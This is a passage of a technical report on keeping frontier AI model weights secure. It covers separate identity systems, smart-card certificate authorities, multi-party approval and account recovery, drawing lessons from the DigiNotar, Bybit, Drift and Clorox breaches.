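Anyone left alone with the root key when it is created could keep a copy, so companies create root keys in a scripted, witnessed session called a key ceremony. For example, staff might meet in a locked room with a computer that has never been on a network. A hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them, then generates the root key.

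The staff then split the secret that activates the HSM among five custodians, so that any three can use it together. They can do this by choosing a parabola whose height at zero is the secret and giving each custodian a different point on the curve. Any three custodians can work out the parabola from their points, and so recover the secret, but two points are consistent with every possible secret. An attacker therefore has to corrupt three custodians, and the company can lose two shares and still use the root.

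Three custodians activate the HSM, and the root certifies the issuing CA. A witness records the fingerprint of the root's public key so the gateway's administrators can later confirm they have installed the right key. The HSM then goes into a safe.

Issuing a card starts with identity proofing, or checking that the applicant is who she claims to be. The US government's standard for staff cards, FIPS 201, covers this step, the infrastructure behind the cards and the accreditation of the organisations that issue them. The current version, NIST's *Personal Identity Verification (PIV) of Federal Employees and Contractors* (2022), also allows remote identity proofing, according to McMorrow Reports' *NIST updates FIPS 201 personal identity credential standard*. An organisation issuing cards for access to model weights should require each applicant to appear in person.

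A passport proves the researcher's name but not that she needs the weights. If the card office relies on the corporate personnel system to confirm that need, an intruder in that system can add an accomplice, who then turns up with a genuine passport. The head of her research team should therefore confirm the request in person. One member of the card office staff checks her documents and another approves the certificate. Her card generates its key in front of them, and they add the certificate to the table before she leaves.

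NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) define three authentication assurance levels, AAL1 to AAL3. Outseer's *New NIST Identity Proofing and Authentication ‘Bible’ Out* summarises AAL3 as giving very high confidence that the person logging in controls a device bound to the account. A weight environment should aim for AAL3, but reaching it is weak evidence that the identity system is independent, because a corporate login could meet AAL3 while a corporate administrator could still bind the account to a different device.

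### Smart cards compared with FIDO2 keys

Most hardware security keys use the FIDO2 standard. When a researcher registers one, the device creates a new key pair for that identity provider alone, and the provider stores the public key in its own database. At each login, the device signs a random challenge together with the website's address. A fake login page has a different address, so the signature it collects does not work on the real page. A smart card also resists phishing, because its signature covers only one connection and a fake page can't reuse it on another.

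The two differ in who can verify them. Only the provider that registered a FIDO2 key can verify it. To identify a caller, a key service normally has to rely on the provider's token, so it would accept a forged token too.

Any system that trusts the CA can verify a certificate, even offline, provided it has a recent revocation list. The gateway, the key service and the approval system can each challenge the researcher's card directly, so an intruder who takes over one of them can't simply forge her login to the others. The three systems would still count as a single layer under RAND's definition, because all of them would fail if somebody took over the CA they share.

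FIDO2 has no CA to protect. Browser-based research tools may also expect tokens and have no way to read a card. NIST's guidelines allow a system to use a login result directly or pass it to other systems, but passing it on again requires a token and a key to sign it. If a weight environment needs an identity provider for such tools anyway, FIDO2 keys that its own staff register in person may work just as well.

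### Microsoft's certificate service

A company that already runs Active Directory can issue smart cards with Active Directory Certificate Services (AD CS), Microsoft's CA software. Administrators write templates that specify who may request each type of certificate and what it contains. *Certified Pre-Owned* (Schroeder and Christensen, 2021) shows how serious the security failures in this setup can be.

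"Certified Pre-Owned" describes eight ways for an intruder to gain control of a domain through Active Directory Certificate Services (AD CS). One of the simplest requires only an ordinary employee's login and a misconfigured certificate template. If the template lets any employee request a login certificate and choose the name on it, the intruder can request one in a domain administrator's name. The certificate authority signs it, so the intruder doesn't need to break into the authority itself.

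Schroeder and Christensen wrote in *Certificates and Pwnage and Patches, Oh My!* (2022) that many organisations had since realised how widespread such mistakes were. Another researcher had found a flaw in the software itself that could give an attacker control of a domain. By August 2025, researchers had published eight more escalation techniques, doubling the original number, according to SpecterOps' *Certify 2.0* (2025).

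If a company issued its smart cards for weight access from the corporate AD CS, an attacker on an employee's laptop could use any of these routes to get a researcher's certificate. A separate AD CS in the weight environment's own forest would keep corporate employees from reaching the certificate templates. It would still need careful configuration, so for a couple of hundred cards, CA software that doesn't use Active Directory may be easier to secure.

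### DigiNotar had a vault and lost control anyway

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that sold certificates for websites and government services. It kept its CA keys in HSMs and its main CA servers in a room that staff needed a hand scan and a PIN to enter. Two people had to approve a certificate request, and an authorised employee had to activate the CA's key with a smart card. Despite these controls, an intruder issued at least 531 false certificates in July 2011.

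*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report by the security firm Fox-IT, traces the intruder's route. He entered DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June, moved into the office network and reached the CA servers on 1 July. DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments, but its firewall rules contained many exceptions. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) found that all the CA servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and a weak password gave access to all of them. They included the root CA's server, which would normally be kept offline.

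The HSM protected the keys from copying but not from misuse. Once an employee had activated a key, the CA software signed requests automatically, so an intruder with administrator rights on the server could submit his own. Two-person approval took place in a separate application, which he could bypass. DigiNotar could not produce records of when staff had activated the keys. For one server, which issued certificates for electronic payments, the smart card needed to activate the key had reportedly been in a vault throughout. If so, and if nobody had left the key active beforehand, the intruder could not have issued certificates from that server.

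DigiNotar discovered the false certificates on 19 July, nine days after the first was issued, when staff repaired a routine check that compared issued certificates with the company's office records. The CA servers' own logs were much less useful because the intruder controlled those servers and had tampered with the logs. Hoogstraaten and colleagues therefore couldn't rule out further false certificates.

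DigiNotar's responder made this worse because it followed the normal rule of answering "good" for any serial number that had not been revoked, including numbers it had no record of. On 1 September, DigiNotar switched the responder to a list of known valid certificates, the same approach as the weight environment's table.

By then, attackers had used a false Google certificate to intercept traffic from about 298,000 internet addresses, 95 percent of them in Iran. DigiNotar had not promptly told its customers or the authorities about the breach, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a note from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

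An AI company could easily repeat the central mistake by joining its issuing CA's server to the corporate domain so that the usual team can patch it. Any corporate domain administrator could then issue certificates whenever the CA's key was active, even if the company had held a careful key ceremony and kept the server in a locked room.

### Two flaws in the chips

Smart cards also depend on the companies that make their chips. Two serious flaws, ROCA and EUCLEAK, were in cryptographic software from the German manufacturer Infineon.

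The ROCA flaw affected RSA, a widely used type of key. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and it is secure only if those primes are hard to recover. Infineon's software chose primes with a recognisable structure, which made recovering them much easier. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker could calculate the private key from the public key alone, without touching the card. For 2,048-bit keys, a common length, the computation cost $20,000 to $40,000. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) reported a later method that was more than ten times as efficient in some cases. Even the original price is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model, and a thief needs only one researcher's key.

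Nemec and colleagues confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number might be hundreds of times higher. The flaw affected 800,000 Estonian identity cards and at least a billion chips worldwide, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018). Estonia learned of it from the researchers, after official channels and the vendor had failed to warn it. Cardholders could renew their certificates online without visiting an office. In a weight environment, online renewal would give attackers another way in, and the few users can go to the card office instead.

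EUCLEAK affected elliptic-curve signatures, a newer alternative to RSA. The time the chip took for one calculation varied slightly with secret values, and an attacker could measure this variation from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. NinjaLab, the security laboratory that discovered the flaw, needed a few minutes of measurements on a YubiKey, a popular hardware key, to extract a private key and clone the device. The attack requires expensive equipment and expertise, but a second team has since reproduced it (Kondziela, 2025, *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*).

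Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) doesn't give the number of affected keys, but lists every YubiKey 5 with firmware older than version 5.7 as affected. Owners can't update the firmware, and Yubico did not offer a replacement programme. The flaw also affected Yubico's small HSM, the YubiHSM 2. An attacker who had physical possession of one and a credential that allowed signing could copy an elliptic-curve CA key from it. Custodians should therefore never leave anyone alone with an HSM.

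The two flaws affected different kinds of login:

| | ROCA (2017) | EUCLEAK (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | The public key and enough computing power | The device, specialised equipment and often a PIN or password |
| Certificate with an RSA key generated on the chip | Vulnerable | Not affected |
| Certificate with an elliptic-curve key | Not affected | Vulnerable if the attacker has the PIN |
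| FIDO login | Not affected (FIDO U2F, the older standard) | Vulnerable by default |

A company that responded to ROCA by moving from RSA to elliptic-curve keys on Infineon chips would have exchanged one flaw for another, EUCLEAK. Chips with the ROCA flaw had passed US and international certification evaluations, and EUCLEAK went undetected through about 80 such evaluations over 14 years. Operators of a weight environment should assume that their cards will fail at some point, and keep a stock of devices that use a different manufacturer's chip and software.

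EUCLEAK also weakened attestation, which is how a FIDO2 key proves who manufactured it, so a counterfeit could pass as a real YubiKey. This is a problem if researchers enrol their own keys remotely, but not if the environment's staff hand out the keys.

### When the CA is independent

A company's own CA is independent of the corporate login only if nobody in corporate IT can control any of four things: its administrators' accounts, the servers it runs on, the enrolment of new cards and the table that links certificates to accounts. Control of any one of them may be enough to subvert the CA. Attackers took over DigiNotar through its administrators' accounts and servers. The company can also lose control of enrolment through a carelessly configured AD CS template, and of the table by relying on the corporate directory to match certificates to accounts.

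The servers include easily forgotten ones, such as the machine that stores the CA's backups or hosts its virtual machines. The revocation list is less critical, but the weight environment should publish its own and have the gateway refuse logins when the list is out of date. A missed update would then lock everyone out and stop all work until somebody signed a new list.

A company that meets these conditions has built most of a second identity plane. It still needs separate administrators, its own records of people and a way to replace lost cards, so running a CA saves little work compared with running a second identity provider. The main security gain is that each system can check the researcher's card directly, without relying on a token that someone could forge.

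## Does approval by several people survive the takeover of one login system?

Even if a company separates its identity systems well, a signed-in researcher, or a thief who has taken over her session, may still be able to copy the weights without anyone else's approval. The usual remedy is multi-party authorization, which requires two or more people to approve an action before it runs. RAND, the SL5 draft, OpenAI and Anthropic all use some form of it. It works well against the theft of one account, but much less well against an intruder who controls the identity provider, because he can sign in as the approvers too.

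### From request to copy

Suppose a researcher needs to copy a model's weights to a second cluster for an experiment. She submits a request that names the file, the destination, the reason and how long she needs access. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues prefer reasons that software can check, such as a ticket number, to free text. Their chapter, *Design for Least Privilege*, appears in *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), a book by Google engineers.

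The system shows the approvers the request. An approver can judge a request to make one copy of a named file on a named cluster, but has to guess what someone will do with four hours of administrator access to the storage system. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend building tools that each do one thing, so that approvers know exactly what they are authorising.

Each approver signs in and accepts or refuses. In Amazon Web Services' (AWS) approval service, a team might require approval from any three of its five members. A request lapses after 24 hours, and not responding counts as a refusal, according to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*.

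The system then runs the policy check, confirming that enough eligible people have approved, that none of them is the requester and that the request hasn't changed since they saw it. Each approval could include a fingerprint of the request to reveal any changes. If the request passes, the researcher receives permission for this one copy, and that permission expires after perhaps an hour. The system records who asked, who agreed and what ran in a log that none of them can edit.

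An approval's expiry date matters. In April 2026, thieves took about $280 million from the cryptocurrency exchange Drift, where control of the settings required approval from two of five keyholders. Drift believes the attackers deceived staff into approving transactions in advance, according to Protos' *Inside the $280M Drift hack*. A feature of the Solana blockchain kept those approvals valid until the attackers used them, taking control within minutes. *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Solana's developers have since proposed removing the feature.

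### Approval in a database and approval by key

In an ordinary workflow tool, an approval is an entry in a database. The tool has permission to copy the weights or let others copy them, and it does so once the database shows enough approvals. An intruder who can sign in as the approvers can create those entries. Anyone who can change the tool's code or policy can make it release the weights without them.

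Cryptography can make the action impossible until the approvers contribute something that only they hold. One method is to split the key that decrypts the weights. To split it between two holders, the company gives one a random number and the other the key minus that number. Adding the two parts restores the key. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, so neither part alone reveals anything about the key. The parabola from the key ceremony splits a key among five holders so that any three can restore it.

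When the holders of a split key combine their parts, whoever controls the machine they use can keep the whole key and never ask for approval again. A time limit on the approval doesn't help, because the key will still decrypt any copy of the encrypted weights. The holders should therefore combine their parts inside a hardware security module that decrypts the weights without releasing the key.

Another method gives each approver their own private key, and the system counts valid signatures. Intelligent CISO's *How Bybit’s multi-signature crypto wallet was compromised* explains that cryptocurrency owners do this with multi-signature wallets, in which a set number of keys must sign each transaction. On a public blockchain, many independent computers check the signatures. Inside a company, a single server may check them, and an intruder who controls that server can skip the check. Again, the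 remedy is to run the check in tamper-resistant hardware that also holds the decryption key.

Neither method adds much protection if the approvers keep their keys behind the corporate login. For example, if five custodians store their parts of a key in a password manager that opens with single sign-on, an intruder who controls the identity provider can collect all five.

### How much does a second approver help?

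Suppose that copying the weights requires two named people, the researcher who asks and one approver, and that both sign in through the corporate identity provider. Each year, an intruder has a 5 percent chance of taking over the provider and a 3 percent chance of stealing any given account another way, such as through a fake login page. These figures are invented, like those in the earlier example.

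If two approvers log in through the same provider, an intruder who takes over that provider gets both accounts. Otherwise, he has to steal them one by one. With a 5 percent chance of taking over the provider and an independent 3 percent chance of stealing each account, his chance of stealing both separately is 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09 percent. His total chance of getting both is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0009, or about 5.1 percent. A third approver lowers this to about 5.0 percent, and no number of further approvers can lower it below 5 percent.

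Suppose the approver signs in through a second provider, which has a 2 percent chance of being taken over. The probability of losing the researcher's account is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03, or 7.85 percent, and the probability of losing the approver's is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03, or 4.94 percent. Multiplying the two gives a probability of about 0.4 percent that both are lost.

| Accounts the intruder needs | Yearly chance that he gets them |
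|---|---|
| One account | 7.9% |
| Two named accounts, one provider | 5.1% |
| Three named accounts, one provider | 5.0% |
| Any two of five accounts, one provider | 5.8% |
| Two named accounts, separate providers | 0.4% |
| The same, with a 20% chance of crossing from the first provider to the second | 1.3% |

The 0.4 percent figure assumes that the two providers fail independently, that accounts are stolen independently, and that neither kind of failure makes the other more likely. All three assumptions are optimistic. For example, a caller who has fooled one member of a team may be able to fool her colleagues with the same story. The figure rises to 1.3 percent with the earlier example's 20 percent chance of an attacker crossing between providers.

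The example also assumes that a thief can use both accounts together if both are compromised in the same year. The thief would actually have to use both before the company notices and before a request expires, so the figures are somewhat too high.

Letting any two of five people approve lets work continue when someone is away, but it gives a thief ten pairs of accounts to choose from. The thief's chance of stealing a pair without compromising the provider rises from 0.09 percent to about 0.85 percent.

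A company could get part of the benefit of separation with little effort by moving only a handful of approvers to a second login provider and leaving its researchers on the corporate one. An intruder who took over the corporate login could then no longer approve a copy of the weights, but could still do whatever a researcher can do without approval. This arrangement therefore helps much more where researchers work through a limited interface than where they can read the weights directly.

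### Google's second device

Barrett and colleagues point out a similar weakness in approvers' computers. In a large organisation, approvers all tend to have the same centrally managed workstations, so an attacker who can compromise one can probably compromise several. The classic answer is to give people a second, more secure workstation. Google's engineers found this expensive and hard to keep up once managers had moved on to other concerns, but Microsoft has done something similar for tens of thousands of administrators.

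Google's alternative requires confirmation from a locked-down phone for very risky operations. The employee starts the operation on her workstation. A separate service sends the details to her phone, and when she confirms them there, the service signs a statement that she did. The production system won't act without that statement. Google's engineers found that people accept tighter restrictions, including a short list of permitted apps, on a phone than on a workstation.

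In what Barrett and colleagues call three-factor authorization, an employee confirms her own request on her phone. This doesn't stop a dishonest insider, because she can confirm the request herself. A second person's approval does, but it gives little protection if both people's workstations have been compromised. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest requiring both, with the second person approving through an ordinary web page.

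This design addresses compromised workstations. For it to survive a takeover of the identity provider as well, the weight environment's own staff have to enrol and manage the phones, as they must the hardware keys and laptops.

### Where AWS keeps its approvers

In June 2025, AWS launched its Multi-party approval service to protect what it calls logically air-gapped vaults, which are backup stores isolated from the customer's main accounts. If an intruder locks a company out of those accounts, a team of approvers can let a new account read the backups.

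The approvers' identities are in IAM Identity Center, the AWS login service. AWS's *Set up Multi-party approval* warns that an administrator of that service could change approvers' passwords and pose as them, and strongly recommends connecting an external identity provider to prevent this. But if the company connects its ordinary single sign-on, its corporate identity administrators could pose as the approvers instead. IAM Identity Center accepts only one identity source, so a company can't split a team's approvers between two.

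In February 2026, AWS added a requirement that approvers enter a six-digit code sent to their registered email address. The code is meant to stop Identity Center administrators from resetting an approver's credentials and voting in her name. But if the corporate login also opens her email, an intruder who has taken over that login can read the code.

AWS also describes a stronger arrangement for a company that fears losing its whole AWS organisation, the structure that groups its accounts. The company creates a separate organisation in advance, with an independent identity provider, and puts the approval team there, so the approvers don't depend on the logins the intruder has taken over.

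This design is good for recovering data, but it also creates another way to steal model weights. A backup of the weights is a full copy, and the approvers can release it to an account outside the company's main organisation. If the account requesting the backup belongs to the same recovery organisation as the approvers, one intruder may be able to both request and approve its release. The recovery organisation therefore needs at least as much protection as the weight environment, even if nobody expects to use it.

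A company couldn't use AWS Multi-party approval to approve ordinary copying of weights. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists only a few protected operations, in AWS Backup and in AWS Payment Cryptography, which manages cryptographic keys for payment companies.

The payment service added multi-party approval in April 2026. A customer can now require two or more people to approve the import of a root certificate, even if the person importing it already has permission. This prevents one dishonest or impersonated administrator from changing what the whole service trusts. A weight environment needs the same rule for its own trust settings, such as the gateway's list of accepted issuers. Otherwise, an intruder could add an issuer and use its credentials to pose as every approver.

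AWS enforces approval by several people through its approval service, so the decision still depends on how the approvers log in. A hardware security module that works only when three custodians present their own keys doesn't have that dependency.

### Bybit's signers all used the same website

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, at the time the largest theft of its kind. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to the North Korean state. Bybit had kept the money in a multi-signature wallet that required at least three people to sign each transfer, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). The thieves got the signers themselves to sign the transfer, rather than stealing their keys.

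Bybit's staff prepared and viewed transactions on the website of Safe{Wallet}, another company's product, and signed them with small hardware devices. The attackers compromised a Safe developer's laptop and took over his AWS sessions, which let them avoid the second login factor, according to Safe's account in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). Safe required that factor only once every 12 hours, and the attackers had to fit their activity around the developer's working day, according to heise online's *Billion-dollar coup*. They then added malicious code to the website. Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* reports that public web archives captured both the original and the altered code on 19 February.

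Two days later, Bybit's staff began a routine transfer. The website showed them the correct address and details but sent a different transaction to their devices. Every signature on that transaction was valid, and it replaced the program that ran the wallet with one the attackers controlled.

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said afterwards that he hadn't checked the transaction on his device's own screen. Checking might not have been enough, because such devices don't show the full meaning of what the user is signing (Trail of Bits, *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*, 2025).

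Four days after the theft, the security firm Trail of Bits thought the attackers had also compromised the signers' own devices. Two days later, Bybit (2025) announced that two outside forensic firms had found no sign of an intrusion into its systems. If those firms are right, three people with separate keys and clean computers approved the theft because they all relied on one website.

A weight environment could repeat this even if its approvers used separate identity providers. Suppose both approvers open the same approval page, which an intruder has altered. The page shows a request to copy some evaluation results, but their smart cards sign a request to copy the weights. If the page has a 1 percent chance of being compromised each year, the 0.4 percent in the table becomes about 1.4 percent, and most of that risk comes from the page.

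Trail of Bits recommends that signers recalculate the transaction's fingerprint on a separate secure machine and compare it with the one on the signing device. People may not keep doing this for long. Requests in a weight environment are easier to check, because "copy model A to cluster B" fits on the device's small screen, which an intruder on the laptop can't alter. The device has to build that sentence from the request itself, not accept it from the web page.

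Two of the firm's other suggestions don't depend on anyone reading carefully. Bybit could have limited where the wallet could send funds, or delayed transfers so that somebody could cancel them. A weight environment could likewise block copying to any machine outside a short fixed list, whatever the approvers sign. It could also delay every full copy by a day and notify people who had no part in approving it. Changes to the list or the delay would need the same protection, since the attackers at Drift removed the exchange's withdrawal limits once they had control.

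### Fatigue, collusion and emergencies

If every experiment needs approval, a dangerous request will look like all the others, and an approver who sees forty requests a day will probably stop reading them. A company can reduce the number by requiring approval only for dangerous actions. RAND would let no more than 20 people copy weights, and full copies should be rare enough for approvers to examine each one.

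Social pressure can have the same effect as fatigue. Barrett and colleagues give the example of an engineer who doesn't feel able to refuse a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing at her desk. They consider the system of little value unless approvers can refuse in practice. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having independent staff audit some or all approvals.

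Audits help more when a thief needs more approvals. Suppose auditors examine a random 10 percent of approvals and recognise every bad one. A thief who needs one approval has a 90 percent chance of escaping them, while one who needs 20 to extract the weights in pieces has only a 12 percent chance (0.9 to the power of 20). Random audits therefore suit small, repeated releases. An audit after a full copy comes too late, so somebody independent should review the request before the copying starts.

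AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends sending each team a test request every 90 days to find approvers who no longer respond. A company could also test whether approvers read what they approve by occasionally sending a request they should refuse.

Collusion is harder to prevent, because two people who agree to steal the weights can do so while following the procedure. Requiring more approvers makes collusion less likely but makes releases easier to block. If three of five approvers must agree, any three can release the weights, and any three can prevent a release by refusing or being absent. A requester also shouldn't choose her own approver, since she might choose a friend. The system could pick one at random from another team.

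However, an approver from another team may not understand the request. Barrett and colleagues describe the same problem with auditors, where a teammate is best placed to notice something odd but may be too close to the person to be objective. Google has teams review their own members' emergency access, while a central group looks for signs of intrusion across the company. For a full copy of the weights, a company could require one approver who knows the research and another who doesn't work with the requester. This wouldn't stop a group that includes both approvers, so limits on where the weights can go still matter.

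Engineers need a way to bypass approval and restore service if the approval system fails, or if approvers are asleep during an outage. Barrett and colleagues call this a breakglass mechanism, after the glass over a fire alarm. They advise restricting it to the team that keeps the system running, monitoring it closely, and testing it regularly. The bypass for network access checks should work only from specific rooms with extra physical security, so that an intruder who had taken over every login would still have to enter the building.

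If engineers use the bypass every week, it becomes the normal way in. Google's teams review each use, partly to find tasks that need a safer tool.

The emergency bypass can be narrower for model weights than in most systems, because few emergencies require a new copy of the weights within minutes. Most require engineers to restart a service on machines that already have the weights, or to shut something down. One person should be able to stop a copy, lock an account or disconnect a cluster without approval, because a mistake would only lose some work. No emergency procedure should let one person send the weights somewhere new.

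## How do help desks and account recovery reconnect separate systems?

People lose smart cards, break hardware keys and forget PINs, so every login system needs a way to replace them. An account is no more secure than the easiest way to replace its credential. A thief who can't copy a researcher's card can try to persuade someone to issue him a new one in her name. If the people who issue cards rely on corporate systems, they reconnect the company's two identity providers, even though the settings in both stay the same.

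### Three ways back to the corporate side

The most obvious link is a help desk that serves both systems. Its agents need tools that can reset logins in the weight environment, and they probably sign in to those tools through corporate single sign-on. A caller has to persuade only one agent to reset a login. An intruder who controls the corporate identity provider doesn't need to call, because he can sign in as an agent and reset the login himself.

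Recovery messages create another link. Many systems email or text a code to a user who can't sign in. If the code goes to the researcher's corporate address, anyone who has taken over the corporate login can read it, just as they could read the codes that AWS emails to approvers. A text to her personal phone doesn't depend on the corporate login, but a thief may persuade her mobile carrier to move her number to his SIM card.

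The two systems are linked less visibly when the weight environment relies on a corporate login or personnel record to issue a credential. Suppose a web page lets researchers register a new hardware key after signing in with their company account. Even if the gateway rejects every corporate token, an intruder with a forged one can use the page to register a key that the gateway accepts. Personnel records carry a similar risk. A careful help desk agent might call a researcher back to confirm her request, but if an intruder has changed her number in the staff directory, the agent will reach the intruder instead.

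The earlier worked example gave an intruder a 20 percent chance of crossing from the corporate system to the second one. Any of these links could raise that chance enough to undo the benefit of separation. If crossing were certain, requiring both logins would leave the yearly risk at 5 percent, the same as plain federation, and relying on the second login alone would raise it to 6.9 percent.

### How callers get logins reset

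Scattered Spider, a criminal group, targets large companies and the contractors that run their help desks. The July 2025 update to FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), a joint advisory with Canadian, Australian and British agencies, explains that the group often works over several calls. The callers first learn what information the help desk requires to reset a password. They then collect those details about one employee from social media, leaked databases and further calls. Finally, they pose as the employee and ask the desk to reset her password or move her second login factor to a device they control.

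The agencies recommend phishing-resistant logins, but even a hardware key won't protect an account if a help desk agent registers the caller's key in place of the employee's. Keeping the reset procedure secret doesn't help much either, because the group uses its first calls to learn the procedure.

The FBI and CISA also report that the group searches a victim's chat and email for discussion of the intrusion, and often joins the calls where staff plan their response. The weight environment's staff should therefore not discuss resets or suspected break-ins over corporate chat.

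The most detailed public account of such calls comes from a lawsuit. In July 2025, the bleach maker Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, over an attack in August 2023. According to The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, Clorox alleges that an intruder phoned the desk several times on 11 August, posing as an employee. It says the agents never checked who was calling, and that they reset the employee's passwords for Okta and the company's remote-access network, reset the Microsoft second factor twice, and changed the phone number that received login codes.

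The intruder then allegedly used the same method to take over the account of a second employee, who worked in IT security and had privileged access. Clorox says it noticed the intrusion within about three hours, but still had to take its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand. It puts its losses at $380 million, with about $50 million for repairs and the rest from being unable to ship products (Insurance Journal, 2025).

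Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow range of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. In March 2026, a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the case proceed (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). According to *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, a note by the law firm Hunton, the court treated password and second-factor resets as critical security functions, not minor administration. The ruling does not establish that Clorox's account is true.

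Clorox's procedure might not have stopped a prepared caller even if the agents had followed it. They were supposed to verify callers with an identity-checking tool called MyID. If that was unavailable, they could ask for the employee's username and manager's name, which Scattered Spider's callers would probably have looked up beforehand. Clorox also required agents to email the employee and the manager after a reset, and alleges that they never did. If the system sent these emails automatically, they would go out even when a caller had fooled the agent.

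Archie Norman, chairman of the British retailer Marks & Spencer, told MPs that attackers entered the company's systems on 17 April 2025 through "sophisticated impersonation", which partly involved a third party. The impersonator had the details of a real individual, according to House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Norman did not say whether anyone had reset a login. The company noticed the intruders two days later and shut down many of its systems to contain them. It suspended online shopping for nearly seven weeks, according to Claims Journal's *UK Companies Should Have to Disclose Major Cyberattacks, M&S Says* (2025), and estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance and other recoveries.

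Norman pointed out that 50,000 people worked on Marks & Spencer's systems, and that an attacker needed to succeed with only one of them. A company that size can't easily ask everyone who forgets a password to visit an office, but this is practical for a weight environment with one or two hundred users. Marks & Spencer took a similar approach after the attack by requiring staff to be inside a protected data centre to work on the systems it was restoring.

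### What NIST's rules allow

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* let an account with a very strong login have a much weaker recovery process. They recognise four ways to recover an account:

- a code that the user saved when she enrolled
- a code that the system sends to her email, phone or postal address
- a code that it sends to a trusted associate
- a repeat of the original identity check

Even at AAL3, the highest assurance level for logging in, a user may be able to recover an account with two codes of different kinds, or with one code and a password. A researcher could therefore need a hardware key for every login, yet be able to register a new key with her password and a code sent to her corporate email.

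The exception is an account whose owner passed NIST's strictest identity check, in which staff meet the owner in person and record a biometric such as a fingerprint. The owner must match that original biometric to recover the account. A weight environment should apply this rule to everyone and keep the biometric records itself so that corporate staff can't replace them.

NIST also allows an organisation to design its own recovery method, such as a conversation with a support agent, if it analyses the risk and documents the method. A company could therefore follow the guidelines and still have a help desk that resets logins by phone.

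### Recovery inside the weight environment

The best way to make recovery secure is to reduce how often people need it. NIST recommends that users have at least two separate ways to log in. When a researcher first collects her card, the card office can register a spare, mark it inactive and lock it in a safe. If she loses the first card, the staff only have to confirm that she is the same person and activate the spare.

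Researchers shouldn't be able to register their own spare login devices online. NIST requires users to log in at a suitably high assurance level before adding a device, but that doesn't stop an attacker who already controls the researcher's laptop.

Two staff members should approve each replacement card, mainly so that neither can issue one to an accomplice alone. Meeting the researcher and checking her biometric protects better against an impostor than a second approval does.

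A waiting period gives the real researcher time to object. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an impostor has a 10 percent chance of getting past the card office, and that the researcher or her manager sees a warning within a day 90 percent of the time. If a new card starts working only after that day, his chance of success falls to 1 percent. If the warnings go to corporate email that he controls, he can delete them, and his chance goes back to 10 percent.

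NIST requires a notice after every recovery and at least two notification addresses for each account. At AAL3, the organisation must also send a letter. But NIST sets no minimum wait before the new key works, so an impostor could use it for days before the letter arrives. The weight environment's staff should hold the new card until someone has reached the manager on a phone number that those staff recorded in person.

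The wait could be shorter for a spare card from the safe, because the office registered it before anyone had a reason to impersonate its owner. A researcher who has lost both cards should wait the full day.

### A researcher loses her card while travelling

Suppose a researcher is at a conference in Singapore when someone steals the bag containing her card and the laptop she uses for the weight environment. She phones the card office. The person who answers asks for only a password or a few personal details, then immediately removes her card and laptop from the lists of accepted devices.

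A weak check is acceptable here because the call can only remove access. NIST requires just one login factor for such a report and advises organisations to treat a lost device as stolen. A prankster could lock her out, but NIST considers that usually less serious than leaving a stolen device active.

She then asks for a temporary login to finish an experiment. The office refuses, even though her voice is familiar and her story is true. An intruder who could read the corporate calendar would know she was in Singapore and could tell the same story.

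If the experiment is urgent, a colleague who already has access can run it under his own name, with the usual approvals. Nobody lends him her account or mails her spare card to the hotel. If the company allows work on the weights only from its own buildings, she couldn't have run it from Singapore anyway.

On Friday she visits the card office with her passport. Two staff members compare her biometric with the one on file, tell her manager and activate the spare card. They issue a new laptop from the weight environment's own stock and register another spare for the safe. She has lost up to four working days.

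A small group loses little working time to this. If 150 researchers each lose a card once every five years, the office handles 30 lost cards a year. If each loss takes up two working days, the group loses 60 days a year, or about 0.2 percent of its working time. Most people will lose their cards near the office and be back at work much sooner. A company with research sites on several continents would probably need a card office at each site.

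### Sealed accounts for when the card office is locked out

The card office also needs a way to recover its own access, because its staff could all lose their cards in one fire or a faulty rule could block every login. Emergency accounts like those Microsoft recommends for cloud tenants would let staff back in, but these accounts are also a recovery route that an attacker will look for.

An emergency account in the weight environment should be able to enrol a new card officer and repair the login rules, but not to open the weights. The company could seal the account's hardware key in a numbered bag in one safe, keep its PIN in a second safe, and give different people access to each safe.

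Two people should test the account by opening both safes, signing in, enrolling a fictitious officer and deleting him again. They should also confirm that the alarm reached someone outside the card office, then change the PIN and reseal everything. If they only check that the bag is still there, the company might not discover that the account has expired until an emergency.

### When nobody can recover the key

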